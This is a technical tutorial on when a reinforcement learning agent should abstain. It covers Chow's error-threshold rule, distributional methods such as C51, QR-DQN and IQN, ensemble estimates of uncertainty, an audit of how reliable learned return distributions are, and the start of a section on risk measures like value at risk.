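# Learning When to Abstain with Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning

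## Acting, abstaining and the error threshold

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward based on the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to robots, board games, energy storage and the training of language models. In many of these settings the agent must always act. In other tasks it may abstain by stopping, declining to answer, or handing the decision to a person. Whether it should abstain depends on how likely acting is to go wrong, how bad the result would be, and what happens if it abstains.

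Two extensions of the standard method are relevant to that choice. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the probability of each possible total score instead of only the average. A risk-sensitive objective gives bad totals more weight than an average would. For example, conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of only the worst cases. Both extensions build on the standard theory, which is already enough to answer much of the question.

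### States, rewards and values

At each time step the agent observes a *state*, meaning its current situation, and picks an *action*. The environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and issues a *reward*, a number that may be negative. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking actions. The *return* from some point onward is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come,

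G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. Chance enters at every step, so the return is a random quantity: the same policy, started from the same state, can end well one day and badly the next.

A *value function* averages over that randomness. The value of a state is the mean return from it under a given policy, and the action value Q(s, u) is the mean return when the agent takes action u in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An agent that knew the action values of the best policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

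Q-learning is a way to estimate those values from experience. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Suppose it takes u in state s, receives r and lands in s′. It then moves the old entry a small step, of size η, towards the reward plus the best value it currently expects from the new state:

Q(s, u) ← Q(s, u) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, u)].

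Over repeated updates, late rewards come to affect the estimated values of the decisions that led to them. When there are too many states to store these values in a table, a neural network estimates them instead. The agent must also sometimes try actions with lower estimated values, because otherwise it can't correct those estimates if they are wrong.

### Abstaining and deferring

To *abstain* is to choose not to act or answer, and to receive a known fallback outcome instead. The *abstention reward* represents the value of that fallback. To *defer* is to abstain by passing the decision to a human, an expert or a backup policy. Formally, abstaining is just another action, with a value known in advance.

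Most of the theory of abstaining comes from classification, where a program assigns a label to each input and abstaining is called "rejecting" the input. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) survey that work in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* and describe its central trade-off. A program that almost always answers may answer badly, but one that almost never answers is useless even if it is accurate. The *abstention rate* is the share of cases in which the program abstains, and *selective accuracy* is its accuracy on the rest. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, write selective accuracy as P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error)). Both numbers are needed to judge a program, because it can raise its selective accuracy by answering only the easiest cases.

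An agent may be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the environment, such as the toss of a fair coin, and more data does not remove it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from limited data or experience and can be reduced by collecting more. Hendrickx and colleagues draw a related distinction between novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training data, and ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model cannot recover the right relation. The two distinctions do not match exactly, because ambiguity can arise even when nothing in the environment is random. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relation stays wrong however much data is added.

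Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty both raise the chance of failure, so the distinction between them doesn't affect a single decision. It matters a good deal for learning, because acting reduces epistemic uncertainty, whereas abstaining usually teaches the agent nothing about what would have happened if it had acted.

### The threshold for one decision

Take a task with one decision and two outcomes. An agent that acts gains g if it is right and loses l if it is wrong; an agent that abstains receives a. Write p for the *probability of error*, the chance that acting ends in failure given what the agent observes. Acting is then worth, on average,

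(1 − p)g − pl = g − p(g + l).

An agent that maximises expected reward acts only when this exceeds a, which rearranges to

p < (g − a) / (g + l).

The right-hand side is the *error threshold*. Its numerator is what the agent loses by abstaining when it would have been right, and its denominator is the difference in value between success and failure. The formula assumes that the fallback's value lies between those two. The agent should never act if the fallback is better than success, and should always act if the fallback is worse than failure.

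Suppose a correct action gains g = 10, an error loses l = 50, and abstaining gains a = 2. The threshold is then an error probability of 8/60, about 13.3%. At 5%, acting gains 9.5 − 2.5 = 7 on average, more than the 2 from abstaining, so the agent acts. At 15%, the agent should abstain even though acting still gains 1 on average, because abstaining gains 2. At 20%, acting loses 2 on average, so the agent abstains.

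With only two outcomes, an error threshold is an expected-value rule, so an ordinary Q-learner with an abstain action learns the same behaviour without estimating p. Given enough experience, its value for acting settles near g − p(g + l), its value for abstaining settles at a, and it picks the option with the larger value.

The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) assigned a weight to each consequence of the machine's decisions and minimised the expected total. It also minimised the error rate for a given rejection rate, as an alternative. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then described the optimum rejection rule and the general relation between errors and rejections. The usual modern version, which also appears in *Classification with Rejection Based on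 Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021), sets the loss at 0 for a correct label, 1 for a wrong label and c for a rejection. The classifier rejects an input when its most probable label has a probability of 1 − c or less.

Each outcome's cost is how far its reward falls short of the reward for success, so success costs 0, failure costs g + l and abstaining costs g − a. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) derives a threshold for general costs, which for these three is (g − a)/(g + l). Dividing all three costs by g + l gives Chow's version, with c equal to the error threshold. The running example is therefore Chow's rule at c ≈ 0.133, under which the agent acts only when it is more than 86.7% sure. Doubling all three rewards, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the threshold.

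Work on classifiers usually assumes that c is below one half. With two labels to choose from, the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so a classifier with a higher c would never reject anything. An agent acting in the world may have no action that succeeds even half the time, but acting can still be right if the fallback is bad enough. With a = −40 in the example, the threshold rises to 50/60, or 83%, so the agent should take an action that fails four times in five. Similarly, an emergency operation that will probably fail can be worth attempting if the patient will otherwise die.

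Soen (2025) points out in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* that proving the rule optimal takes about a line. The expected cost is an average over inputs, and the choice at one input does not affect the cost at any other, so one can minimise the cost at each input separately. In a sequence of decisions, the choices are no longer independent, because acting now changes which states come later.

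A made-up batch of 100 cases shows how the threshold relates to the two measures of performance. Suppose the probability of error is 2% in 60 cases, 10% in 20 and 40% in the other 20, with the same rewards as before.

| Policy | Abstention rate | Selective accuracy | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every case | 0% | 88.8% | 328 |
| Abstain above 13.3% | 20% | 96% | 648 |
| Act only on the 2% cases | 40% | 98% | 608 |

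The third policy has the best selective accuracy but earns less than the second because it abstains in 20 cases where acting was worth 4 and abstaining was worth 2.

Designers often cannot say how bad an abstention is compared with an error, for instance when errors lead to deaths and referrals take hours. They can instead minimise the abstention rate while keeping errors on the answered cases below a set level, or minimise those errors at a given abstention rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that these two formulations and Chow's lead to the same kind of strategy. The classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss, answers if that loss is below a threshold, abstains if it is above, and may have to choose randomly between answering and abstaining if the two are equal.

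With explicit rewards, though, the threshold depends only on the rewards, while with a target it also depends on the mix of cases. If the batch above had only 20 easy cases instead of 60, a target of 96% selective accuracy would let the agent act on just a third of the 10% cases, even though acting on each one is still worth 4, against 2 for abstaining. This is a reason to prefer explicit rewards when someone can justify their values.

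The value of abstaining can also vary between inputs. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost c(x) that depends on the input, so the threshold does too. In the running example, a specialist on call might make abstaining worth 8, which lowers the threshold to 2/60, or 3.3%. If abstaining causes a delay that makes it worth −10, the threshold rises to 20/60, or 33.3%.

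All of this takes p as known, but in practice the agent has to estimate it. Fumera and colleagues show that, with two overlapping classes, a classifier accepts inputs it should reject where it overestimates the probability of the first class, and rejects inputs it should accept where it underestimates that of the second. Raising a single threshold corrects the first error but worsens the second, so they use a separate threshold for each class. They tested this on remote-sensing images of farmland in England that combined optical and radar channels, with 5,820 test pixels from five kinds of land cover. At every rejection rate up to 20%, a nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate with separate thresholds than with a single one. However, they tuned the thresholds for both rules on the test data, which favours the rule with more thresholds, so the size of the gain is doubtful even if their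 explanation of the errors is right.

The rule requires only knowing whether a probability exceeds the threshold, not its exact value. Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe that with c = 0.2, a classifier can predict a label that is more than 80% likely, whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. They use this to train classifiers that learn only which side of the threshold an input falls on. Similarly, an agent's estimate of p in the running example can be quite wrong, as long as it falls on the correct side of 13.3%.

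### Where a fixed threshold fails

Suppose the loss from failure rises from 50 to 5,000 but the agent keeps its threshold of 13.3%. At a 5% probability of error it still acts, and the average result is 9.5 − 250, or about −240. The 13.3% threshold was correct only for the original loss. With the new loss, the formula gives 8/5,010, or 0.16%, and an agent with that threshold would abstain.

Recalculating the threshold helps if the designer knows the loss and there is only one, but even classifiers often face two, one for each kind of error. Suppose a referral has a loss of 1, a false alarm 5 and a missed disease 50. Hu gives a separate threshold for each label, which is the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from wrongly giving that label. A classifier should then output "ill" only if the chance of being wrong is below 20%, and "healthy" only if it is below 2%.

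The problem is worse when a single action can fail in several ways. Suppose 4 attempts in 100 lose 50, 1 in 100 loses 5,000, and the rest gain 10. The probability of error is 5%, the same as when acting had a mean return of 7, but the mean return is now −42.5. No threshold on the probability of error can separate these two situations, because that probability is the same in both. They can be separated by the general form of Chow's rule, which both Franc and colleagues and Soen state, and under which the agent abstains when the expected loss from acting exceeds the loss from abstaining. In reinforcement learning, this means comparing mean returns.

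The mean also has problems. An agent that tries the action above 100 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing the large loss. In that case, its running average will be near 7.6, well above the 2 it would get for abstaining. Even an exact mean does not distinguish a certain reward of 7 from the original gamble, with its 5% chance of losing 50, though someone who could not survive the loss would have good reason to treat them differently.

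To abstain well, an agent has to learn what may happen if it acts, including losses too rare to show up in a short run of experience. It has to learn how to compare those possible outcomes with the fallback, using the mean or a more cautious standard its designer has chosen. When one decision leads to another, it also has to learn when to stop, because abstaining now also gives up whatever later steps might have brought.

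## Estimating the probability of error from a learned return distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates a *return distribution*, the probability of every possible return, for each state and action. The agent can use this distribution to estimate its probability of error without a separate model to predict failure.

### The distributional Bellman equation

Write Z(s, u) for the random return when the agent takes action u in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The mean of Z(s, u) is the ordinary action value Q(s, u). Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, build on an equation that relates the distribution in one state to the distributions in the states that may follow:

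Z(s, u) =ᴰ R(s, u) + γZ(S′, U′).

R(s, u) is the immediate reward, which may be random. S′ is the next state, which the environment draws at random, and U′ is the action the policy picks there. Z(S′, U′) is uncertain because the agent doesn't know which state it will reach and because the return from each state also varies. The discount factor γ shrinks that later return towards zero. The D on the equals sign means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, not that they are equal on every run. Taking the mean of both sides gives the standard equation behind Q-learning.

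Suppose the gamble in the running example, which gains 10 with probability 95% and loses 50 with probability 5%, comes after a preparatory step with reward −1, and that γ = 0.9. From the preparatory step, the return is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 with probability 95%, or −1 − 0.9 × 50 = −46 with probability 5%. The mean is 5.3. Suppose instead that the preparatory step leads to the gamble only half the time, and otherwise to a state with a guaranteed return of 7. The return is then 8 with probability 47.5%, −46 with probability 2.5% and 5.3 with probability 50%. The mean, Q, is still 5.3, but the chance of the large loss has halved.

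When the agent is learning to act well, U′ is usually the action with the highest mean return in S′. The distribution then adds information but doesn't change behaviour unless the designer also changes the rule for choosing actions. For a fixed policy, the update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two estimates closer by a fixed factor, so repeating it converges to a single fixed point. Every practical algorithm approximates the distribution because no computer can store an arbitrary one.

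### C51: fixed returns, learned probabilities

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced C51 in 2017. For each action, a neural network outputs the probabilities of 51 fixed returns, called atoms, evenly spaced between a minimum and a maximum that the designer chooses. This example of one update uses only seven atoms, at −50, −40, −30, −20, −10, 0 and 10. The agent has just taken the preparatory step above, received −1 and arrived at the gamble.

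1. The network computes a distribution for every action in the new state, and the algorithm selects the action with the highest mean. This step uses a *target network*, as *Plasticine* (2025) describes, which is an older copy of the weights that keeps the target from shifting at every update. Here the selected action has 95% of its probability on 10 and 5% on −50.
2. The algorithm multiplies each atom by γ and adds the reward, which moves 10 to 8 and −50 to −46. If the task has ended, the target is just the reward.
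3. It moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearer end of the range.
4. Neither 8 nor −46 is an atom, so the algorithm divides the probability of each between the two nearest atoms, with more going to the closer one. Of the 95% on 8, 76 percentage points go to 10 and 19 go to 0. Of the 5% on −46, 3 points go to −50 and 2 go to −40.
5. The network adjusts its predicted probabilities pᵢ for the original state and action towards these target probabilities mᵢ. It does so by minimising −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ, the part of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and prediction that depends on the prediction.

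Each transition shows only one of the possible next states, but over many transitions the predicted probabilities come to reflect all of them, weighted by how often each occurs.

Step 4 keeps the mean at 5.3 but raises the variance from about 139 to 155. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that this projection preserves the mean if every return lies within the range of the atoms, but *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) points out that C51 overestimates the variance in doing so. Small programming errors can also lose probability. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles a value that lands exactly on an atom separately, because the distance formula would otherwise give both of its shares a weight of zero.

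The fixed range is more dangerous for an agent that must decide whether to abstain. The earlier action with a 1% chance of losing 5,000 has a true mean of −42.5. If the lowest atom is −50, step 3 turns the loss of 5,000 into a loss of 50, and the estimated mean becomes 7. The estimated probability of some loss is still 5%, but an agent that compares 7 with a fallback of 2 will act when it should abstain. The designer therefore has to know the worst possible loss before training.

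### QR-DQN and IQN: fixed probabilities, learned returns

QR-DQN, which Dabney and colleagues introduced in the quantile regression paper, instead fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. For each action, its network outputs N returns θ₁, …, θ_N, each with probability 1/N. The designer therefore doesn't have to specify a range of returns, and the algorithm doesn't need to project the target distribution onto fixed atoms.

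Each θᵢ estimates a quantile. The quantile at level τ is the value that the return falls below with probability τ, so the quantile at 0.5 is the median. QR-DQN uses the levels τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2N), the midpoints of N equal intervals. With N = 20, the levels run from 0.025 to 0.975 in steps of 0.05. The paper proves that quantiles at these midpoints minimise the 1-Wasserstein distance to the true distribution, which is the area between the two cumulative probability curves.

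The network learns quantiles through a lopsided loss. If δ is the target minus the estimate, the quantile loss is

ρ_τ(δ) = τδ when δ ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|δ| when δ < 0.

The loss per unit of error is τ when the estimate is too low and 1 − τ when it is too high. At τ = 0.1, each target above the estimate raises it with weight 0.1, and each target below lowers it with weight 0.9. These effects balance when one target in ten lies below the estimate, so the estimate settles at the 0.1 quantile.

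Take the same transition as before, with 20 quantiles. In the new state, the gamble has one quantile at −50 and 19 at 10.

1. The algorithm averages the quantiles of each available action and selects the action with the highest average. For the gamble, the average is 7.
2. It multiplies the selected action's quantiles by γ and adds the reward, which gives one target at −46 and 19 at 8.
3. It compares each of the 20 estimates for the original state and action with each of the 20 targets, and applies the quantile loss to all 400 differences.
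4. It moves each estimate in proportion to its level τᵢ minus the share of targets below it.

Suppose the two lowest estimates both start at −20, and a fraction 0.05 of the targets (one in 20) lies below them. The lowest estimate has a level of 0.025, which is less than 0.05, so repeated updates move it down towards −46. The next has a level of 0.075, which is more than 0.05, so it moves up towards 8.

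Many implementations replace the quantile loss with a Huber version, which is quadratic for errors smaller than a cut-off κ and therefore smooth at zero. In the quantile regression paper's tests on 57 Atari games, this version had a median score of 211% of human performance, against 199% for the strict loss and 178% for C51. However, *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Robaglia and colleagues, 2019) uses the strict loss because the Huber version gives biased quantiles. The bias matters more when κ is large compared with the spread of returns. This is a reason to use the strict loss when probabilities will be read from the output, despite its slightly lower game score.

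Implicit quantile networks (IQN; Dabney et al., 2018) take the quantile level τ as an extra input and output the return at that level. During training, the algorithm draws levels at random between 0 and 1 and applies a quantile loss to pairs of them. The trained network can estimate the return at any level, so the designer can choose how many levels, and which ones, the agent uses to make a decision. Neither QR-DQN nor IQN ensures that estimates increase with the level, but *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) mentions later variants that do.

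Game scores don't show that these distributions are accurate, because the agents in those comparisons chose actions by their mean returns. In the quantile regression paper, Dabney and colleagues tested accuracy more directly, using a small two-room grid with random wind. They ran a fixed policy 1,000 times from the starting state to measure the true distribution, and trained a 32-quantile learner for 10,000 episodes. The learned distribution got closer to the measured one during training, but a fixed policy in a small grid is about the easiest case.

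### Reading off the probability of error

To get a probability of error from a return distribution, the designer first sets a failure level f and classes any return below it as a failure. With QR-DQN, the estimate is the share of quantiles below that level:

p̂ = (number of θᵢ below f) / N.

With C51, the estimated probability of error, p̂, is the total probability on the atoms below f. With IQN, it is the share of uniformly sampled quantile levels whose returns are below f. The agent then compares p̂ with the error threshold, which is 13.3% in the running example.

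For the gamble itself, without the preparatory step and with f = 0, the true quantile is −50 at every level below 0.05 and 10 at every level above. With 20 quantiles, only the lowest, at level 0.025, is −50. The estimated probability of error is therefore 1/20, or 5%, and the average of the quantiles is 7, both exactly right. With 5 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.1, so even perfect training puts all five at 10, giving an estimated probability of error of zero and an estimated mean of 10.

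A perfectly trained set of N quantiles rounds the probability of error to the nearest multiple of 1/N, so any probability below 1/(2N) becomes zero.

| Number of quantiles | Lowest level | Estimate when the true probability is 5% | Estimate when it is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 5% | 0% |
| 200 | 0.25% | 5% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 5% | 0.2% |

In the running example, 5 quantiles still lead to the right decision, because the estimate of 0% and the true probability of 5% are both below the 13.3% threshold. Rounding can lead to the wrong decision when failures are rare and the losses are very large. With the earlier loss of 5,000, the threshold is 0.16%, so an agent facing a 0.2% probability of error should abstain. QR-DQN with 200 quantiles, the number that Dabney and colleagues used on Atari, would output a probability of zero and a mean of 10, and the agent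 would act. Its true mean return from acting is about zero, less than the 2 from abstaining. An IQN user can draw more levels close to zero, but the network will have seen few examples of the returns there.

C51 can represent a probability of 0.2%, but projecting returns onto its atoms may move probability across the threshold between success and failure. In the seven-atom example, the true return after the preparatory step was −46 with probability 5%. If f = −45, the projected distribution gives a probability of error of 3%, because projection moved the other 2 percentage points to −40. With 51 atoms over the same range, the two atoms next to −46 are both below −45, so the estimate is the correct 5%.

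Discounting makes the choice of f harder. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 50 ten steps away lowers the present return by only 17.4, so a failure level of −45 would miss it. Designers can avoid this by choosing rewards so that the sign of the return identifies failure. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) trained simulated trucks to cross an intersection where obstacles hid some of the other traffic. A truck received 10 for crossing, −10 for a collision or near miss, and 0 otherwise. Under these rewards, a return is negative only if a collision or near miss occurs, however late.

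In one state with a hidden car approaching, Hoel and colleagues' IQN agent estimated negative returns only at quantile levels below about 0.1. The agent drove on because that maximised its mean return. It collided in 10.8% of the thousand test episodes with sparse traffic. The two figures are close, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the first comes from a single state and the second from many different episodes. Hoel and colleagues also used a Huber cut-off of 10, as large as the rewards, so the agent's outputs are not strict quantiles.

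### Uncertainty that the distribution leaves out

Even a perfectly fitted return distribution describes only aleatoric uncertainty, which both Dabney papers distinguish from uncertainty about the estimate itself. An agent that has succeeded three times out of three may output the same distribution, with every quantile at 10, as one that has succeeded 3,000 times out of 3,000. A network also outputs a distribution in states unlike any in its training, and nothing ensures that this distribution will be wide. An agent that relies on p̂ alone can therefore act confidently where it has no relevant experience.

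The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks, called an *ensemble*, and measure how much their outputs differ. Hoel and colleagues trained ten, and added each experience to each network's training data with probability one half. They also paired each network with a second one, whose random weights stayed fixed, and summed the two outputs. Where there is plenty of data, each trained network learns to compensate for its fixed partner, so the ten sums become similar. Where there is little data, the differences between the fixed networks remain uncorrected, so the sums still differ.

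Clements and colleagues argue that two networks are enough if each one outputs many quantiles. They train both on the same targets but pull the weights of each towards a different random starting point. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty is

σ² = (1/2N) Σ (qᵢᴬ − qᵢᴮ)²,

where qᵢᴬ and qᵢᴮ are the two networks' estimates of quantile i. Each quantile gives a noisy reading of the disagreement, and averaging over them reduces the noise. In an idealised case, they calculate that the estimate of σ is within 21% of the right value with 32 quantiles, and within 8% with 200, with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that errors in different quantiles are independent. That is doubtful for a single network, whose quantiles all depend on the same internal layers.

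One experiment by Clements and colleagues includes an option to abstain. An agent sees the features of a mushroom and decides whether to eat it. Eating an edible one earns 1 on average, eating a toxic one loses 3, and not eating earns 0. By the formula for one decision, the agent should eat only if the probability that the mushroom is toxic is below 1/4. Clements and colleagues used the disagreement between networks to guide exploration, and their agent lost less reward while learning than one that explored purely at random. For an edible mushroom, a partly trained agent was much less certain about the lower quantiles than about the rest. Those lower quantiles determine p̂, so the probability of error can be uncertain even when the mean is well known.

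The paper also acknowledges that the measure covers uncertainty about the current prediction, given the targets, but not uncertainty about states further ahead. For example, two networks may make similar predictions in a familiar corridor even though neither has learned what lies beyond the door at the end.

Some methods take less computation than training two separate networks. *Dropout* gives a range of answers from one network by switching off random parts of it at each prediction. In the mushroom task, it did slightly worse in the long run than two separate networks. *DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses several output heads with different initial weights and treats the spread of their action values as a distribution separate from the return distribution. This lets the agent be cautious about what it hasn't learned while staying neutral about randomness in the returns. The paper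 also describes earlier work that used *random network distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate a fixed random one on the states the agent visits. A large imitation error suggests that the agent has rarely visited a state, but it doesn't show whether acting there is dangerous.

Hoel and colleagues estimate aleatoric uncertainty by averaging each quantile over the ten networks and taking the variance across quantiles. They estimate epistemic uncertainty by averaging the quantiles within each network and taking the variance across networks. The agent acts only if each variance is below its own threshold. Otherwise a backup policy stops the truck before the intersection if it still can.

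In dense traffic, with no uncertainty limits, the agent collided in 0.9% of test episodes and took 32.0 seconds on average to cross. An aleatoric limit σₐ of 1.5 reduced collisions to 0.3% but raised the time to 47.2 seconds. Adding an epistemic limit of 1.0 reduced collisions to 0.0% at 48.9 seconds. Tightening the aleatoric limit to 1.0 instead also reduced them to 0.0%, but raised the time to 71.1 seconds. The last few collisions seem to have come from situations the agent had rarely met, and the epistemic limit, a threshold on disagreement, prevented them and added much less time. These collision counts are small, though, since 0.3% is about three episodes in 1,000.

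In a second test, Hoel and colleagues put an ensemble agent without quantiles in faster traffic than it had trained on, raising the other cars' maximum speed from 15 m/s to as much as 25 m/s. Collisions rose sharply when the agent had no limit on disagreement among its ensemble members. With a strict limit, collisions fell almost to zero, though the truck more often ran out of time waiting.

Variance is a poor substitute for the probability of error. In the running example, the variance of the return is 3,600 × p(1 − p), which is 171 whether p is 5% or 95%. As failure becomes certain, the variance falls to zero and the rule classes the decision as safe. An agent that abstains can avoid this by computing p̂ separately from each network, then comparing the average of these estimates with the error threshold and their spread with a second limit.

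Suppose ten networks all estimate a 5% probability of error in one state. In another state, nine estimate 0% and one estimates 50%, so the average is also 5%. If the ensemble represented the agent's uncertainty correctly, the average would be enough to make a single decision, and the agent should act in both states. But the average may be badly wrong in an unfamiliar state, so a second limit, on disagreement between the networks, guards against errors in the ensemble. The rewards alone can't determine where to set this limit.

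### An audit of learned distributions

The methods so far assume that the learned distribution roughly matches the actual returns, at least in familiar states. Prasad (2026) tested this assumption for QR-DQN, C51 and IQN in the preprint *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* The main experiments used 33 agents trained on MinAtar's simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. Together with additional experiments, which included two agents trained on the full Atari games, they covered 2,450 states and 9.6 million *rollouts*, which are simulated continuations of the game from a saved state.

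For the agent's two best actions in a state, the audit takes the 1-Wasserstein distance between their return distributions and subtracts the difference between their means. This excess is zero if one action is at least as good at every quantile, in which case anyone with a sensible attitude to risk would prefer that action. It is positive only if each action is better in a different part of the distribution. For example, a guaranteed return of 7 and the gamble from the running example have equal means and a distance of 5.7, so the excess is 5.7. Guaranteed returns of 7 and 2 have a distance of 5 and a difference in means of 5, so the excess is zero. Prasad treats a positive excess in the learned distributions as a prediction that the choice involves a trade-off between risks.

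To test a claim, Prasad restarted the game from the saved state, 2,000 times for each action on MinAtar, and measured the excess in the actual returns. Prasad counted a claim as refuted if the learned excess was too large to be consistent with the measured returns at 95% confidence. Prasad counted a trade-off as confirmed if the measured excess was larger than chance would produce, judged by randomly reassigning returns between the two actions. Prasad also corrected for multiple tests, aiming to keep false findings to about 10% of all findings.

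The strongest claims are those in the top 2% of states by learned excess. For QR-DQN, the rollouts refuted between 66% and 84% of them, depending on the game. For C51, they refuted 81% in Breakout, 95% in Seaquest and 57% in Asterix. The figures for IQN were 64%, 79% and 40%. The rollouts confirmed no trade-off in any of the 882 states from the C51 and IQN agents. For these two algorithms, they refuted only 5–16% of weaker claims, mainly because a small claim is hard to prove wrong.

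Selecting the largest claims also tends to select the largest errors, so some would be refuted even if the networks' rankings were informative. Prasad used a permutation control, which kept the sizes of the claims but assigned them to states without regard to the true outcomes. The control produced a pattern of refutations statistically indistinguishable from the real one, so the networks' strongest claims gave no detectable information about where the real trade-offs were.

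For controls with known answers, Prasad trained agents in a small grid world with deliberate trade-offs between risks, some close to the smallest the audit could detect. The audit confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs. The correlation between learned and measured excess was 0.89–0.92 across the positive controls, compared with −0.11 to 0.08 for C51 and IQN on MinAtar. The audit can therefore detect real risk, and the networks can learn it in at least some environments.

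In 14 of the 70 Breakout states with the strongest QR-DQN predictions, the learned distributions were extremely wrong. The agent had already lost the ball and could not recover it. All 2,000 continuations gave the same return, but the network output wide, crossing distributions for the two actions. When every continuation has the same return, the true probability of error p is either 0 or 1, but a wide distribution that straddles the failure level gives an estimate in between.

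Prasad also tested whether the learned distributions helped an agent choose the safer action, meaning the one with the higher mean over its worst 10% of returns. He used only states where the rollouts showed a clear difference. In Breakout, QR-DQN's distributions identified the safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing the action with the higher mean return. The corresponding figures were 34% and 63% in Seaquest, and 52% and 48% in Asterix. C51 did worse than the mean in all three games. The samples were small, with 14 to 35 states per game, but the differences between games are too large to ignore, and Prasad found no way to predict in which games the distributions would help.

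More training did not lower QR-DQN's refutation rate in Breakout, which was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, although the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. When Prasad trained other agents on the same game from different random starts, they reproduced a median of only 3.8% of the size of a strong claim. Most of the learned spread at these states therefore comes from chance variation in training. Prasad attributes this spread to learning from targets that are themselves estimates, under a policy that keeps changing.

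He tried three repairs. Training QR-DQN to maximise the mean of its worst 25% of returns still left 88–98% of the strongest claims refuted. Averaging the quantiles of five networks reduced the share refuted from 95% to 81% in Breakout and to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. Rescaling the claims to fit the rollouts succeeded only by making them so small that they no longer identified any real trade-off. Rescaling would have worked, as it did in the grid world, if the network had ranked the states correctly and got only the sizes of the claims wrong.

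The evidence from full Atari is more limited. For a pretrained QR-DQN agent on Breakout, the rollouts refuted all 14 of the strongest claims. On Seaquest they refuted only 2 of 14, because the claims were hardly larger than the noise, and confirmed none of the other 12. Prasad does not regard this as an independent replication because both agents had trained without the random repetition of actions that he added for the evaluation.

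An agent that abstains when p̂ exceeds a threshold depends on the lower quantiles of these distributions. If their spread is partly an artifact of training, the agent will sometimes abstain when acting is safe and act when it is dangerous. Setting the threshold carefully from the rewards helps little if p̂ is unreliable. The audit also weakens the case for relying on an ensemble's average, but it did not test a rule that abstains when the networks disagree. Such a rule might do better, since separately trained agents rarely matched each other's confident predictions.

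However, the audit tested differences between two actions, not the probability of error. Those differences can be wrong even when each action's chance of falling below a failure level is about right. They can also be right when those chances are wrong, because an equal error in both distributions cancels out. None of the agents could abstain for a known reward. With that option, the comparison would have involved only one learned distribution. The games also contained few real trade-offs between the best two actions, whereas designers usually add an option to abstain because acting carries substantial risk. The grid-world results suggest that the learned distributions may be much better in such tasks.

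The designer could test p̂ directly by restarting the simulator many times from each of several states where p̂ is near the error threshold and counting the failures. If the true probability is 5%, 2,000 rollouts give a standard error of about half a percentage point, which is precise enough to check a threshold of 13.3%. If the threshold is 0.16%, 2,000 rollouts from a state right at the threshold would produce only about three failures, so the designer would need many more rollouts. Physical systems rarely allow even 2,000 restarts from the same state.

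## How risk-sensitive objectives move the point of abstention

An agent with an accurate return distribution still needs a rule for comparing it with the abstention reward. A *risk measure* turns the distribution into one number, and the agent acts if that number exceeds the abstention reward. The mean is the simplest risk measure. Most others give extra weight to low returns, which usually makes the agent abstain sooner. If abstaining gives a guaranteed reward of 2, every risk measure values it at 2, so changing the measure changes only the value of acting.

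The running example is enough to compare these objectives. Acting gains 10 if correct and loses 50 if wrong, while abstaining gains 2. The probability of error p is known to be 5% unless stated otherwise.

### Value at risk and chance constraints

*Value at risk* (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the return Z:

VaR_α(Z) = min{z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α}.

At α = 0.1, the return falls below the VaR at most one time in ten. Finance usually measures losses instead of returns, so its VaR describes the upper tail of losses, and a 95% confidence level corresponds to α = 0.05 here.

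In the running example, VaR at α = 0.1 is 10, because failures make up only half of the worst tenth of outcomes. At α = 0.05 or below, it is −50. An agent that uses VaR therefore acts whenever p is below α, regardless of the size of the loss, and would make the same choice if the loss were 5,000. It can be less cautious than an agent that uses the mean. At α = 0.3, it acts when the probability of error is 20%, although acting then loses 2 on average.

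Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, criticise VaR because it does not measure the size of losses beyond the quantile. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give an extreme example with two options. The first has a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second has a loss of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3, VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so minimising VaR selects the second.

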